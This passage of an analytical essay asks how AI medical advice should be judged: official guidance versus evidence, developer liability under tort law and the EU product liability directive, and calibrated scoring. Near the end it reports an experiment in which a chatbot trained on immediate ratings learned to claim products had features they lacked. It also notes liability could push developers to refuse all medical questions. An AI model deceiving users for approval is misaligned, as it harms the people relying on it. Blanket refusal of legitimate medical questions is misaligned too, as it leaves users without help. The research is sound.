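Official bodies eventually came to roughly agree on masks, but their guidance on childhood vaccines in the United States has diverged. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. That August the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule, which differed from the CDC's on COVID-19 vaccination for young children.

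The gap widened on 5 January 2026, when the CDC cut its list of diseases for routine childhood vaccination to 11. According to Particle.news' *Pediatricians Publish 2026 Vaccine Schedule, Break With CDC’s Reduced List*, the CDC removed the vaccines against influenza, rotavirus, hepatitis A and B, meningococcal disease, RSV (a respiratory virus) and COVID-19 from the routine list. It instead recommended them for high-risk children or left them to "shared clinical decision-making", in which the doctor and family decide case by case. The academy kept all 18 diseases on its list and withdrew its endorsement of the CDC's schedule. Twelve national medical organizations backed the academy. The American Medical Association's *Pediatric vaccines* describes the academy's list as largely the same as the one from 2025, after a new review of safety data and disease patterns.

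The federal health department defended the change, saying the new schedule still protects children against serious diseases "while aligning U.S. guidance with international norms", as quoted in Newser's *Pediatricians Break With CDC on Vaccine Schedule*. Some wealthy countries do recommend fewer vaccines, so the comparison is relevant. But a country's schedule also reflects how common a disease is there and how easily families can see a doctor, and the comparison provides no new evidence about whether a vaccine is safe or works. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *AAP childhood vaccine schedule drives debate about safety and necessity* advises health communicators to stress that the CDC's update did not rest on new safety data or new science. The collaborative openly favours the academy's side, but the department's quoted defence does not cite new safety data either.

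The states were also divided. According to a count by the health policy group KFF, cited by Newser, 27 states and Washington, DC, had said they would not fully adopt the CDC's schedule. The disagreement was still unresolved months later. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reported in August that many pediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some were producing their own information.

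Judging answers by accepted guidance alone is awkward when the guidance changes without new evidence or when recognized bodies disagree. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether babies should routinely have the rotavirus vaccine. "Yes" was correct under the CDC's schedule on 4 January 2026 and incorrect two days later, though nobody had learned anything new about rotavirus in between. It was correct under the American Academy of Pediatrics' schedule on both days. The Bolam test would probably accept an answer based on either schedule, since a recognized body supports each one, but that gives a developer little help in deciding what the chatbot should tell the parent.

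A reviewer could choose between the two schedules by counting their supporters. Twelve endorsements and 27 states are a lot of support, and they show which schedule a family is likely to be offered in a clinic. They are weaker evidence about which schedule is right, since endorsing another body's schedule is not the same as independently reviewing 18 vaccines. The reviewer could instead ask which body gave better reasons for its list, as *Bolitho* suggests, but that means starting to judge by the evidence of the day rather than its accepted guidance. This approach probably favours the academy, which kept its recommendations after a review of the data, over the agency, which dropped several without pointing to new findings about the vaccines.

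Published tests of chatbots during the split are only partly relevant here. In *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, Ross (2026) describes how a University of Pennsylvania research centre tested whether ChatGPT would give evidence-based answers or support vaccine skepticism. But measles was not among the diseases the CDC took off the routine list, so questions about it cannot show what a chatbot does when the two schedules conflict.

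In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder put 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects to the federal government's chatbot in the autumn of 2026 and found both right and wrong answers. The government that runs this chatbot also issued one of the rival vaccine schedules. Anyone marking its answers on routine hepatitis B vaccination would first have to choose between the CDC's schedule of January 2026 and the academy's, because the two differ.

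### What developers ask of their models

Two of the largest AI companies publish long documents on how they want their models to behave, and neither simply tells its models to follow official guidance. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document called *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to base its level of uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and they count deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. They published that text in January 2026, and in late November the web version, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, still had an almost identical preface, which describes the document as the final authority on the company's vision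 for Claude.

The clause covers only how sure Claude should be of a claim. It does not tell Claude to recommend something different from what a health agency recommends. In March 2020, a model could have followed it by passing on the advice to leave masks for hospitals without stating flatly that masks were useless. Askell and colleagues also warn that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. They describe its choices about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices".

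OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions by emphasizing the positions with "the strongest scientific support". Where there were several perspectives, models were to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". That phrase combines two standards that diverge in hard cases. In April 2015, strong evidence supported early peanut feeding, but no new guidance recommended it, and the phrase does not specify how much attention early feeding should have received. In the same version, OpenAI told models to give people information on medical questions and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals.

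OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and described the changes of 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new text has five underlying values. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes them, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Honesty supports judging advice by the evidence, while care, at least in medicine, could support judging it by accepted guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so give little help with difficult cases. A conflict between two official vaccine schedules would be a good example of a difficult case.

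### Should a model ever depart from official advice?

The argument for letting a model depart from official guidance is that official bodies are sometimes wrong in ways a careful reader can see at the time. The academy's peanut rule had almost no evidence behind it, and the Surgeon General's claim about masks went beyond what the trials showed. A model that always deferred would have repeated both, and in January 2026 a model tied to the CDC would have changed its answers on seven diseases overnight. Such a model is also only as trustworthy as whoever controls the agency. A government could change what millions of people hear about vaccines by editing a web page, without persuading anyone or touching the model.

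The famous cases in which official advice was wrong and a dissenter was right are a biased sample, because people forget the many more cases in which the dissenter was mistaken. Whether a model should depart from guidance depends on how often it would be right when it did and how much harm it would do when it was wrong. If a wrong departure does three times as much harm as a right one does good, departing helps on balance only if the model is right more than three times in four. A model could be right much less often than that and still produce fluent arguments every time, and the user usually can't tell the good departures from the bad ones. A model's errors are also less likely to cancel out than those of a thousand independent doctors, because it repeats the same mistake to everyone who asks.

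This objection's weight depends on how good models become at reading medical evidence, and they are improving quickly. But a guideline panel can also have information that trials don't contain. In March 2020 the missing information was how many masks hospitals had left, which a model could not have learned from the influenza trials.

A middle course is for the model to report both the guidance, including who issued it and when, and the evidence, and to point out where they disagree. In April 2015, a good reply about a baby with severe eczema would have explained that guidelines did not yet recommend introducing peanut early, that a randomized trial published that February had found a large benefit for babies like this one, and that the parents should see an allergist before doing so. Reviewers can check each part of this reply against a dated record, and the parents can discuss the disagreement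 with a doctor, who can examine the child.

A model that reports both positions can still mislead people while looking fair, if it gives equal space to one with strong evidence and one with hardly any. Reporting both can also become a way of avoiding the question. A parent with a two-month-old and an appointment on Thursday has to decide about the rotavirus vaccine, and a reply that only lists two schedules is not much use. A better reply would add that the CDC did not point to new safety findings when it dropped the routine recommendation, and that the academy reviewed the data and still recommends the vaccine. It would conclude that the reasons for following the academy are stronger, unless the baby's doctor knows of a reason not to.

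## The view that advice should be judged by how it turned out

A parent who asks a chatbot about peanuts wants to know what will keep her baby well. She cares about the American Academy of Pediatrics' current recommendation only as evidence of that. For this reason, some people judge advice by how it turned out. If following it does harm, they consider it bad advice, however good the adviser's excuse.

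In its crude form, this view means judging advice only by what happened to the person who followed it. Early peanut feeding would count as bad advice for the few children in the LEAP trial who became allergic anyway, so the judgment would mostly reflect luck. A better version is to judge whether the claim behind the advice was true, using everything people have learned by the review date. By this standard, "wait until age three" was bad advice for a high-risk baby in 2005, even if that baby waited and never developed an allergy.

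### Who should bear the loss

A false answer can injure someone even when nobody could have known it was false. Excusing the adviser leaves the loss with the user, who usually has the least power to prevent it. Suppose a chatbot's mistake injures one user in 100,000, and each injury costs €50,000. The company could cover every injury by charging each user 50 cents, whereas an injured user without insurance would have to pay the whole €50,000.

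Justice Roger Traynor of California made this argument in *Escola v Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), after a bottle broke in a waitress's hand. The other judges ruled for her on ordinary negligence grounds. Traynor wanted the company to pay whether or not it had been careless, because it could insure against such injuries and spread the cost among its customers. American courts adopted his approach, known as strict liability, in the 1960s.

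Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), added that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a chatbot's medical advice, that is usually the developer. A user asks about a sleeping remedy once and has no way to check the reply, but the developer can follow medicines agencies' notices, test its model against them every night and correct the answer for everyone.

Excusing developers for dangers nobody has discovered also weakens their incentive to look for them. A duty to search only partly solves this, because an outsider has to show that a reasonable search would have found the danger. A developer that pays for every harmful falsehood has a reason to search whether or not anyone can show this. Steven Shavell also pointed out, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), that a careful firm pays nothing under negligence law for the accidents that still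 happen, so it has too little reason to do less of a risky activity. A developer facing strict liability might stop its model from answering questions about drug doses until the model answered them better.

Making developers pay for the harm their AI's answers do might also discourage good advice. On LEAP's pooled figures, feeding peanut early prevents about 14 allergies per 100 high-risk babies, but a developer earns nothing for the allergies its AI's advice prevents. The developer's cheapest policy may therefore be to refuse all medical questions or to bury each answer in warnings.

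### Asbestos and stained teeth

The Supreme Court of New Jersey adopted something close to the pure outcome view in 1982 and largely abandoned it two years later. The 1982 case, *Beshada v Johns-Manville Products Corp.*, combined six lawsuits by workers with asbestos disease or their survivors. The manufacturers wanted to argue that they could not have warned insulation workers of the danger because medical science did not recognize it until the 1960s. The workers replied that the industry could have known of it in the 1930s.

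The court struck out the defence without deciding who was right about the history, so a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn of a danger that nobody could have known about. Its reasons included spreading the loss and encouraging safety research. The judges observed that scientific knowledge at a given time depends partly on how much industry has spent on research. They also doubted that a jury could sensibly decide what scientists would have discovered decades earlier if somebody had paid them to look.

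That last reason is a good one, and it also counts against the evidence-of-the-day standard. But the court's solution is obviously odd, because the manufacturers' supposed fault was a failure to warn, and nobody can warn of an unknown danger.

*Feldman v Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned an antibiotic, Declomycin. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, gave it to her for infections from infancy until the end of 1963, and it permanently discoloured her teeth. Lederle said it could not have known of this side effect when she started taking the drug. The same court held that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, and it confined its ruling in *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case.

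The court restored only part of the old defense for Lederle. It held drug makers to the knowledge of an expert in the field and required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been available. It also held that a manufacturer that learns of a danger after selling a product may have to warn existing customers. Doctors had written to Lederle about stained teeth while Feldman was still taking the drug, so a defense that worked for 1960 might not have worked for 1963. For AI advice, the shift in the burden of proof may be the most useful part of the decision, because the developer can check what a model's training data contained and whether it ran a search, while an injured user can't.

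### What the European directive does

European law has settled on a similar compromise and is about to extend it to AI. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It requires member states to pass laws that make manufacturers compensate people when a defective product causes death, injury, property damage or loss of private data, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a chatbot's bad tax advice would normally fall outside it.

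The directive lists software as a product, even when customers reach it over the internet, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. The original text applied to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, but *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed the date to 8 December. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but an older product counts as new if an update or an AI system's continuous learning changes it substantially.

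A product that causes harm is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under Article 7(2)(e), courts judging that expectation must consider when the product went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, when it left that control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A chatbot on the developer's own servers therefore never leaves the developer's control, whereas a kettle leaves its maker's control at about the time of sale. This means the chatbot's developer can't rely on how much safety people expected at launch.

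Under Article 7(3), a court may not find a product defective solely because a better one, including an updated version, exists or appears later. A developer can therefore correct an answer without admitting that the earlier version was defective, though a claimant can still use other evidence to show that it was.

Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. European lawyers call this the development risk defence, and the court in *Beshada* rejected it. The preamble to the directive defines that state of knowledge as "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", regardless of what the company itself knew. This test is much stricter than the one in *Roe v Minister of Health*. Under it, the American publications about colouring disinfectant in that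 case might well have defeated the defence.

Article 11(1)(e) leaves some doubt about which date counts. It refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and a company could argue that the "or" lets it choose the earlier date. Recital 52, which explains the defence, mentions only the period of control, and that fits better with the rest of the law. If companies could choose the earlier date, a developer that launched a chatbot in 2027 could still defend itself in 2032 based on what was known in 2027.

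A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Under Article 11(2)(c), it loses this defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within its control. The rule does not remove the separate development risk defence. Recital 51 discusses missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, and adds that the directive does not oblige manufacturers to provide updates. But the article covers safety in general, so a claimant could argue that it applies to outdated medical information.

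### Advice withdrawn three months earlier

Suppose a company launches a health chatbot in Europe in January 2027. At the time, the national medicines agency says adults can safely take a certain herbal sleeping remedy every night. On 1 June the agency withdraws this advice because a new study links nightly use to liver damage. On 1 September the chatbot, answering from old training data, tells a user that nightly use is safe. She follows the advice and damages her liver. Assume for the moment that the directive covers what a chatbot tells people.

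She has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She would argue that people are entitled to expect a health chatbot to stop recommending a medicine within three months of an official safety warning. The company could not defend itself by saying that the chatbot was up to date in January, because it controlled the software throughout. The development risk defence would also fail, because the danger was public knowledge by June. A notice telling users to check with a doctor would not by itself make a defective product safe.

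The directive also makes her case easier to prove. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain the model's internal workings. The company would probably lose, although a court might decide differently if the answer had come three days after the withdrawal.

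Suppose another user received the same answer in May and fell ill that month. The answer was just as false then, but if no accessible research had pointed to the danger, the company could rely on the directive's development risk defence. If an obscure paper in a toxicology journal had reported the liver damage in March, the defence could fail, even if the company had not seen the paper and every official body still approved of the remedy.

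| Rule | May answer, danger not yet discoverable | September answer, three months after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Not liable | Liable if a careful developer would have corrected it by then |
| Directive, with the development risk defence | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| Directive, without that defence | Possibly liable | Probably liable |

A user who asked in May and kept taking the remedy until September is a harder case. The company still controlled the chatbot, but she had already received its answer. If she had an account, the company could have sent her a correction. A court would have to decide whether failing to send one counted as failing to supply an update, and the text of the directive offers little guidance on this.

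### What the member states have done

The last row of the table matters because Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the development risk defence, or introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries whose laws or drafts keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law long has. Finland may therefore come closest to *Beshada*, and the user who fell ill in May might have a claim there that she would lose in Germany. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) note that other countries have narrower exceptions. Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and Germany excludes it for products of genetic engineering.

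Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their laws, and many have been slow. By late summer, Lanphear and colleagues counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished too. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria had a draft, but as of 4 December its government had not put a bill before parliament. A directive does not normally bind private companies until national law implements it, so an injured user's rights could depend for a while on where she lives.

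### Is advice a product?

All of this assumes that the directive covers a chatbot's advice, and it may not. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) concerned a health column in an Austrian newspaper. The columnist, an expert in herbs, recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

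The reader argued that the newspaper was a defective product under the 1985 rules. The Court of Justice disagreed. It treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as its medium. The advice didn't concern the newspaper's presentation or use, so the mistake did not make the newspaper defective. The court left open a claim based on fault, which seems promising because the newspaper printed "hours" instead of "minutes".

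The new directive seems to preserve this distinction. Recital 13 states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product" and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. On one reading, a chatbot's software is therefore a product but the sentences it produces are information, so a user who is hurt by following them is in the same position as the reader with the horseradish. It would be strange, on this reading, for the same false sentence to create strict liability when it comes from a chatbot but not when it appears in a newspaper.

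The other reading starts from the same recital, which also describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". An e-book contains text that an author has already written, but a chatbot composes its text when the user asks, as its developer built it to do. A health chatbot that gives dangerous answers is failing at its main function, whereas a newspaper with a bad column still works as a newspaper. An app that miscalculates an insulin dose also produces only information, yet it would be surprising if the law did not treat it as defective. The directive even counts the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product.

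The second reading is more convincing for a chatbot that a company sells for health advice. It is weaker for a general chatbot that accurately quotes an official web page containing false information, because the error is someone else's and the software has worked as intended. Most answers fall between these two cases. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that the courts will have to work out when software errors justify compensation, and they will probably have to decide how to treat these answers as well.

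If judges choose the narrow reading, people who follow bad AI advice will generally have to prove fault or breach of contract. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

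Neither argument fully addresses the difficult case. The AI Act sets duties for companies but gives an injured user no general right to compensation. The charger comparison works well for the September answer, because everyone knows that chargers should not explode, but less well for the May answer, which agreed with everything known at the time.

### Hormone therapy and the trouble with later consensus

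Judging advice by later knowledge also assumes that the later knowledge is right, which can be risky, as hormone therapy for menopause shows. In the 1980s and early 1990s, observational studies found much less heart disease among women who took oestrogen than among women who did not. In 1992, the American College of Physicians advised that all women should consider hormone therapy to prevent disease. But women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off, which could explain at least part of the difference.

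The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, tested the idea by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take oestrogen with a progestin, or a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early and published the results in July 2002. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, there were about seven more cases of coronary heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers, but five fewer hip fractures. Use of the treatment fell steeply. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on the labels.

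The women in the trial were 63 on average, well past the age at which most women seek help for hot flushes. In 2007 the investigators pooled this trial with a companion trial of oestrogen alone and sorted the women by time since menopause. Among women less than ten years past menopause, those taking hormones had 0.76 times the rate of coronary disease of those taking a placebo. Among women at least twenty years past it, the figure was 1.28. The estimate for the younger group was too uncertain to show a benefit, but it gave little support to the alarm of 2002. By 2022 the Menopause Society, a North American professional body, considered that the benefits of hormone therapy outweighed the risks for most healthy women with troublesome symptoms who were under 60 or within ten years of menopause.

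In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning, and it approved the first revised labels in early 2026. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining for oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. Critics objected that the agency had relied on an invited panel instead of its usual advisory committee process. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force had recommended against using hormones to prevent chronic disease.

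Suppose a doctor in 1995 recommended hormones to a healthy 52-year-old with severe hot flushes. A reviewer in 2003 might have called this advice dangerous, and a reviewer in 2026 would probably call it reasonable, even though nothing the doctor did had changed. If a company had paid compensation because of the 2003 review, it might now seek repayment.

Defenders of the outcome view can reply, fairly convincingly, that the two reviewers may be judging different claims. The trial tested whether hormones prevent chronic disease in women mostly in their sixties, and hormones are still not thought to prevent heart disease in that group. Using them to relieve hot flushes at 52 was always a separate matter. A reviewer who writes down exactly what the adviser claimed, and for whom, will have to reverse fewer verdicts.

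Some verdicts will still change, and defenders can accept that. The effect of the hormones on a given woman in 1995 is fixed, but reviewers can only estimate it. An estimate that includes a large randomized trial is usually better than one that doesn't, even if a better one comes along later. Courts have the same problem when they rely on science, so they decide on the evidence before them and limit how long people can sue. Under the directive, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

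This reply works only if "later" means later evidence. The FDA's label change was based largely on new interpretations of old trials, and the CDC cut its vaccine schedule without citing new safety findings. A reviewer who treats the newest official position as the truth is again judging advice by accepted guidance, and worse, by guidance the adviser could not have seen.

### Paying without blaming

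The outcome view is most persuasive about compensation and least persuasive about blame. Blame is a response to how someone chose, so it should depend on what they could have known at the time. Compensation settles who bears a loss that has already happened, and the adviser's care does not reduce that loss for the person who suffered it. Using one standard for both gives a bad result for one of them. Woolley and Roe received no compensation because the court judged by the evidence of the day, but judging by results would have meant finding a careful anaesthetist negligent.

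The United States separates compensation from fault for vaccines. Since 1988, a national programme has paid people who suffer certain injuries after a recommended vaccine. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants do not have to show that anyone was careless, and a payment does not mean that the doctor should have advised against the vaccine. The directive likewise leaves European states free to compensate people for harm from medicines that were not defective.

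A similar fund for AI advice could pay the user who fell ill after the May answer without anyone having to find the developer negligent. But it would need a rule about which injuries count, because people are also harmed after following good advice. Paying everyone who falls ill after consulting a chatbot would be far too expensive, and paying only when the advice was false would require deciding what was false, with all the difficulties of the hormone case. Vaccine injuries are easier to handle because officials can list the known ones in advance.

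Separating payment from blame does not fully protect careful developers either. A company that pays a large sum for an honest mistake may react much as it would to a fine, and newspapers may report the payment as proof of wrongdoing. A developer might also score its models or their staff by the size of its payments, although a score based on results mixes judgement with luck. Spreading the cost through insurance or a shared fund reduces these effects, but it also weakens the incentive to find errors early unless careless companies pay more. Setting those higher contributions fairly would require examining what each company could have known when the advice was given.

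## When scoring by outcomes rewards good judgement and when it rewards luck

Scoring a chatbot on a single result mostly measures luck. Over enough independent results, the luck tends to cancel out, and judging by outcomes then favours the same advisers as judging by the evidence available at the time. But many medical answers rely on the same guidance and tend to be right or wrong together, so there are far fewer independent results than answers.

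### The Brier score

Results can measure judgement only if advisers state how sure they are. Suppose 85% of medical recommendations of a certain kind are still accepted five years later, and nothing in the evidence available at the time shows which ones will be overturned. Three chatbots pass on the same recommendations. One gives each an 85% chance of still being accepted in five years, which is the best estimate anyone could make. Another gives each 99%, and the third gives each 50%.

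The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the recommendation stands and 0 if it falls. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 0.85 scores 0.15² = 0.0225 when the recommendation stands and 0.85² = 0.7225 when it falls. If such recommendations stand 85% of the time, the average score is 0.85 × 0.0225 + 0.15 × 0.7225 = 0.1275.

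| Stated probability | Cost if it stands | Cost if it falls | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.1471 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

More generally, if recommendations stand with frequency q and the chatbot gives them probability p, its average Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects how unpredictable the subject is, and no adviser with the same evidence can reduce it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule is proper if no other probability gives a better average score than the true one, and strictly proper if, as with the Brier score, every other probability gives a worse one. Counting correct answers is not strictly proper, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.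 It would give the 0.85 and 0.99 chatbots the same mark, because both predict that every recommendation will stand.

The chatbot that says 0.85 has the best average score but never the best score on a single recommendation. The 0.99 chatbot scores best if the recommendation stands, and the 0.5 chatbot scores best if it is reversed. A reviewer who looked only at one reversed recommendation would conclude that the 0.5 chatbot had the best judgement, even though 0.5 favours neither outcome.

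The honest chatbot becomes more likely to outscore the overconfident one as the number of independent recommendations grows. The chatbot that gave 0.85 scores better than the one that gave 0.99 whenever more than 8% of the recommendations fall. The overconfident chatbot has an 85% chance of scoring better on one recommendation, about an 18% chance on 20 independent recommendations, and about a 1% chance on 100.

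All this assumes that the tester chose the recommendations without looking at what happened to them. If half of a test consisted of famous reversals, the 0.5 chatbot would average 0.25 and the 0.85 chatbot about 0.37, so the excessively doubtful chatbot would appear to have better judgement. The chatbots must also answer the same questions. A chatbot that answered only questions from a settled field, where 98% of recommendations stand, could average about 0.02 without being a better judge than one that averaged 0.1275 in a harder field.

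When those conditions are met, the outcome view and the evidence view favour the same forecast on average. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that forecasts an event on several dates before it happens, using only articles available by each date. They proved that the model gets the best expected score under a strictly proper rule by reporting the probability that the information available on each date supports. They also split any shortfall into two parts, one for evidence the model failed to find and one for misjudging the evidence it had. In the peanut case, a chatbot could have failed to find the LEAP trial, or found it and misread it.

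### A million answers and twenty tests

The proof concerns averages, and how reliable an average is depends on how many independent results it includes. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about 20 recommendations, 50,000 on each, and says every time that the recommendation has an 85% chance of holding up. If one recommendation doesn't hold up, all 50,000 answers about it turn out wrong.

The million answers cover only 20 recommendations, so the standard deviation of the share that stood is about 8 percentage points, the same as if the chatbot had answered 20 questions once each. Another million conversations about the same recommendations would not reduce it. If the share turned out to be 70%, six recommendations would have fallen instead of the expected three, which is unlucky but unremarkable. A reviewer who treated the answers as separate tests would expect the share to be within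 about 0.07 percentage points of 85%, and would conclude from a share of 70% that the chatbot was badly overconfident.

The average is even less reliable if some recommendations are much more popular than others. If half the conversations concern one of 20 recommendations and the rest are split equally among the other 19, the average is about as reliable as one based on four equally popular recommendations. The recommendations also may not be independent. In January 2026 the CDC removed vaccines against seven diseases from its routine list in a single decision, so a test scored by the agency's guidance would have counted that decision as seven revisions.

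Researchers who test forecasting models also have to account for outcomes that share a cause. Ye and colleagues evaluated 797 forecasts about only 230 events, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole events. Paleka and colleagues describe how scoring can also reward gambling when outcomes share a cause. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster in 2023 who thought the election was a toss-up could answer every question as if one candidate were certain to win. The gamble would fail half the time, but when it succeeded, the forecaster would probably outscore an honest one who had allowed for both results.

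A developer who tested many versions of a chatbot and released the top scorer could therefore choose one whose risky answers happened to be right. If a major guideline was overturned that year, the winner might be a version that discounted guidelines in general. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one event cannot decide every test. Tests of advice would need long periods, because a typical guideline recommendation lasts for years.

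### Marking by today's consensus

Developers use scores to train models as well as compare them. In reinforcement learning, a program samples a model's answers, scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring rule therefore affects how the model answers every user.

The simplest rule gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under this rule a guess can only help, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 85% sure would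 lose half a point on average by answering, so it scores better by abstaining.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the scoring rule matters. The researchers trained a small language model on 20,000 questions with background paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed for the answer. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, but its stated confidence missed its actual accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. A model that gave nearly 100% confidence to every answer would have about the same gap. When the researchers subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward, accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.1%, and the average gap fell to 3 points.

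The scoring rule keeps the mark for correctness because, under a Brier penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. A chatbot that did this would be honest about its confidence, but its advice would be useless.

Adding a Brier penalty would not teach a model how often medical guidance is later overturned if the answer key were today's consensus. Suppose a developer in 2005 had marked peanut advice against the American Academy of Pediatrics' statement. "Wait until age three" would have been marked right every time, so the model would have scored best by stating 100% confidence. A strictly proper rule teaches a model the probability that an answer matches the key, which here is the probability that it agrees with current guidance. To teach the model about reversals, the developer would have to mark old answers against later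 evidence, which raises the objection to hindsight again.

### Feedback about facts the adviser had

Much of that objection disappears once we separate feedback about facts the adviser could have known when it answered from feedback about facts nobody could have known. The hypothetical chatbot that answered a question about peanuts in July 2015 didn't mention the LEAP trial, which had been public for months. Penalizing it for that omission teaches it to search, but penalizing it for missing the medical societies' August advice would only teach it to guess what committees will do next.

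In the best-known experiment on training with hindsight, the adviser already had the facts that hindsight revealed. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, usually straight after reading them, and training pushes the model towards higher ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) suspected that this rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes. They built a simulated shop where a customer chooses among three products and has one essential requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of each product's features, but the customer has to ask.

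A larger language model played the customers. It talked to two chatbots, chose what to buy and picked one service over the other. In one version of the training it gave this feedback straight after the conversation, while in the other it first received information on whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues scored the purchases on a separate scale. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

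When feedback was immediate, one of the trained chatbots earned almost perfect satisfaction ratings, but its customers' purchases averaged −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When feedback came after the simulated consequences, the same chatbot's ratings were lower, but its customers' purchases averaged 0.18.

The researchers then tested another pair of chatbots on 200 people. Customers rated both well at first, with averages of 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned what they had bought, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. Purchases averaged −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second, and buyers regretted their purchases 64% and 23% of the time, respectively.

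These results are good evidence that raters should see the consequences of advice before judging it, at least when the adviser knows more than the raters do. They do not support blaming an adviser for later discoveries, because the chatbot had the product table throughout. It could see when a feature was "not specified" and could have told the customer. The anaesthetist in *Roe v Minister of Health* had no comparable information about the invisible cracks.

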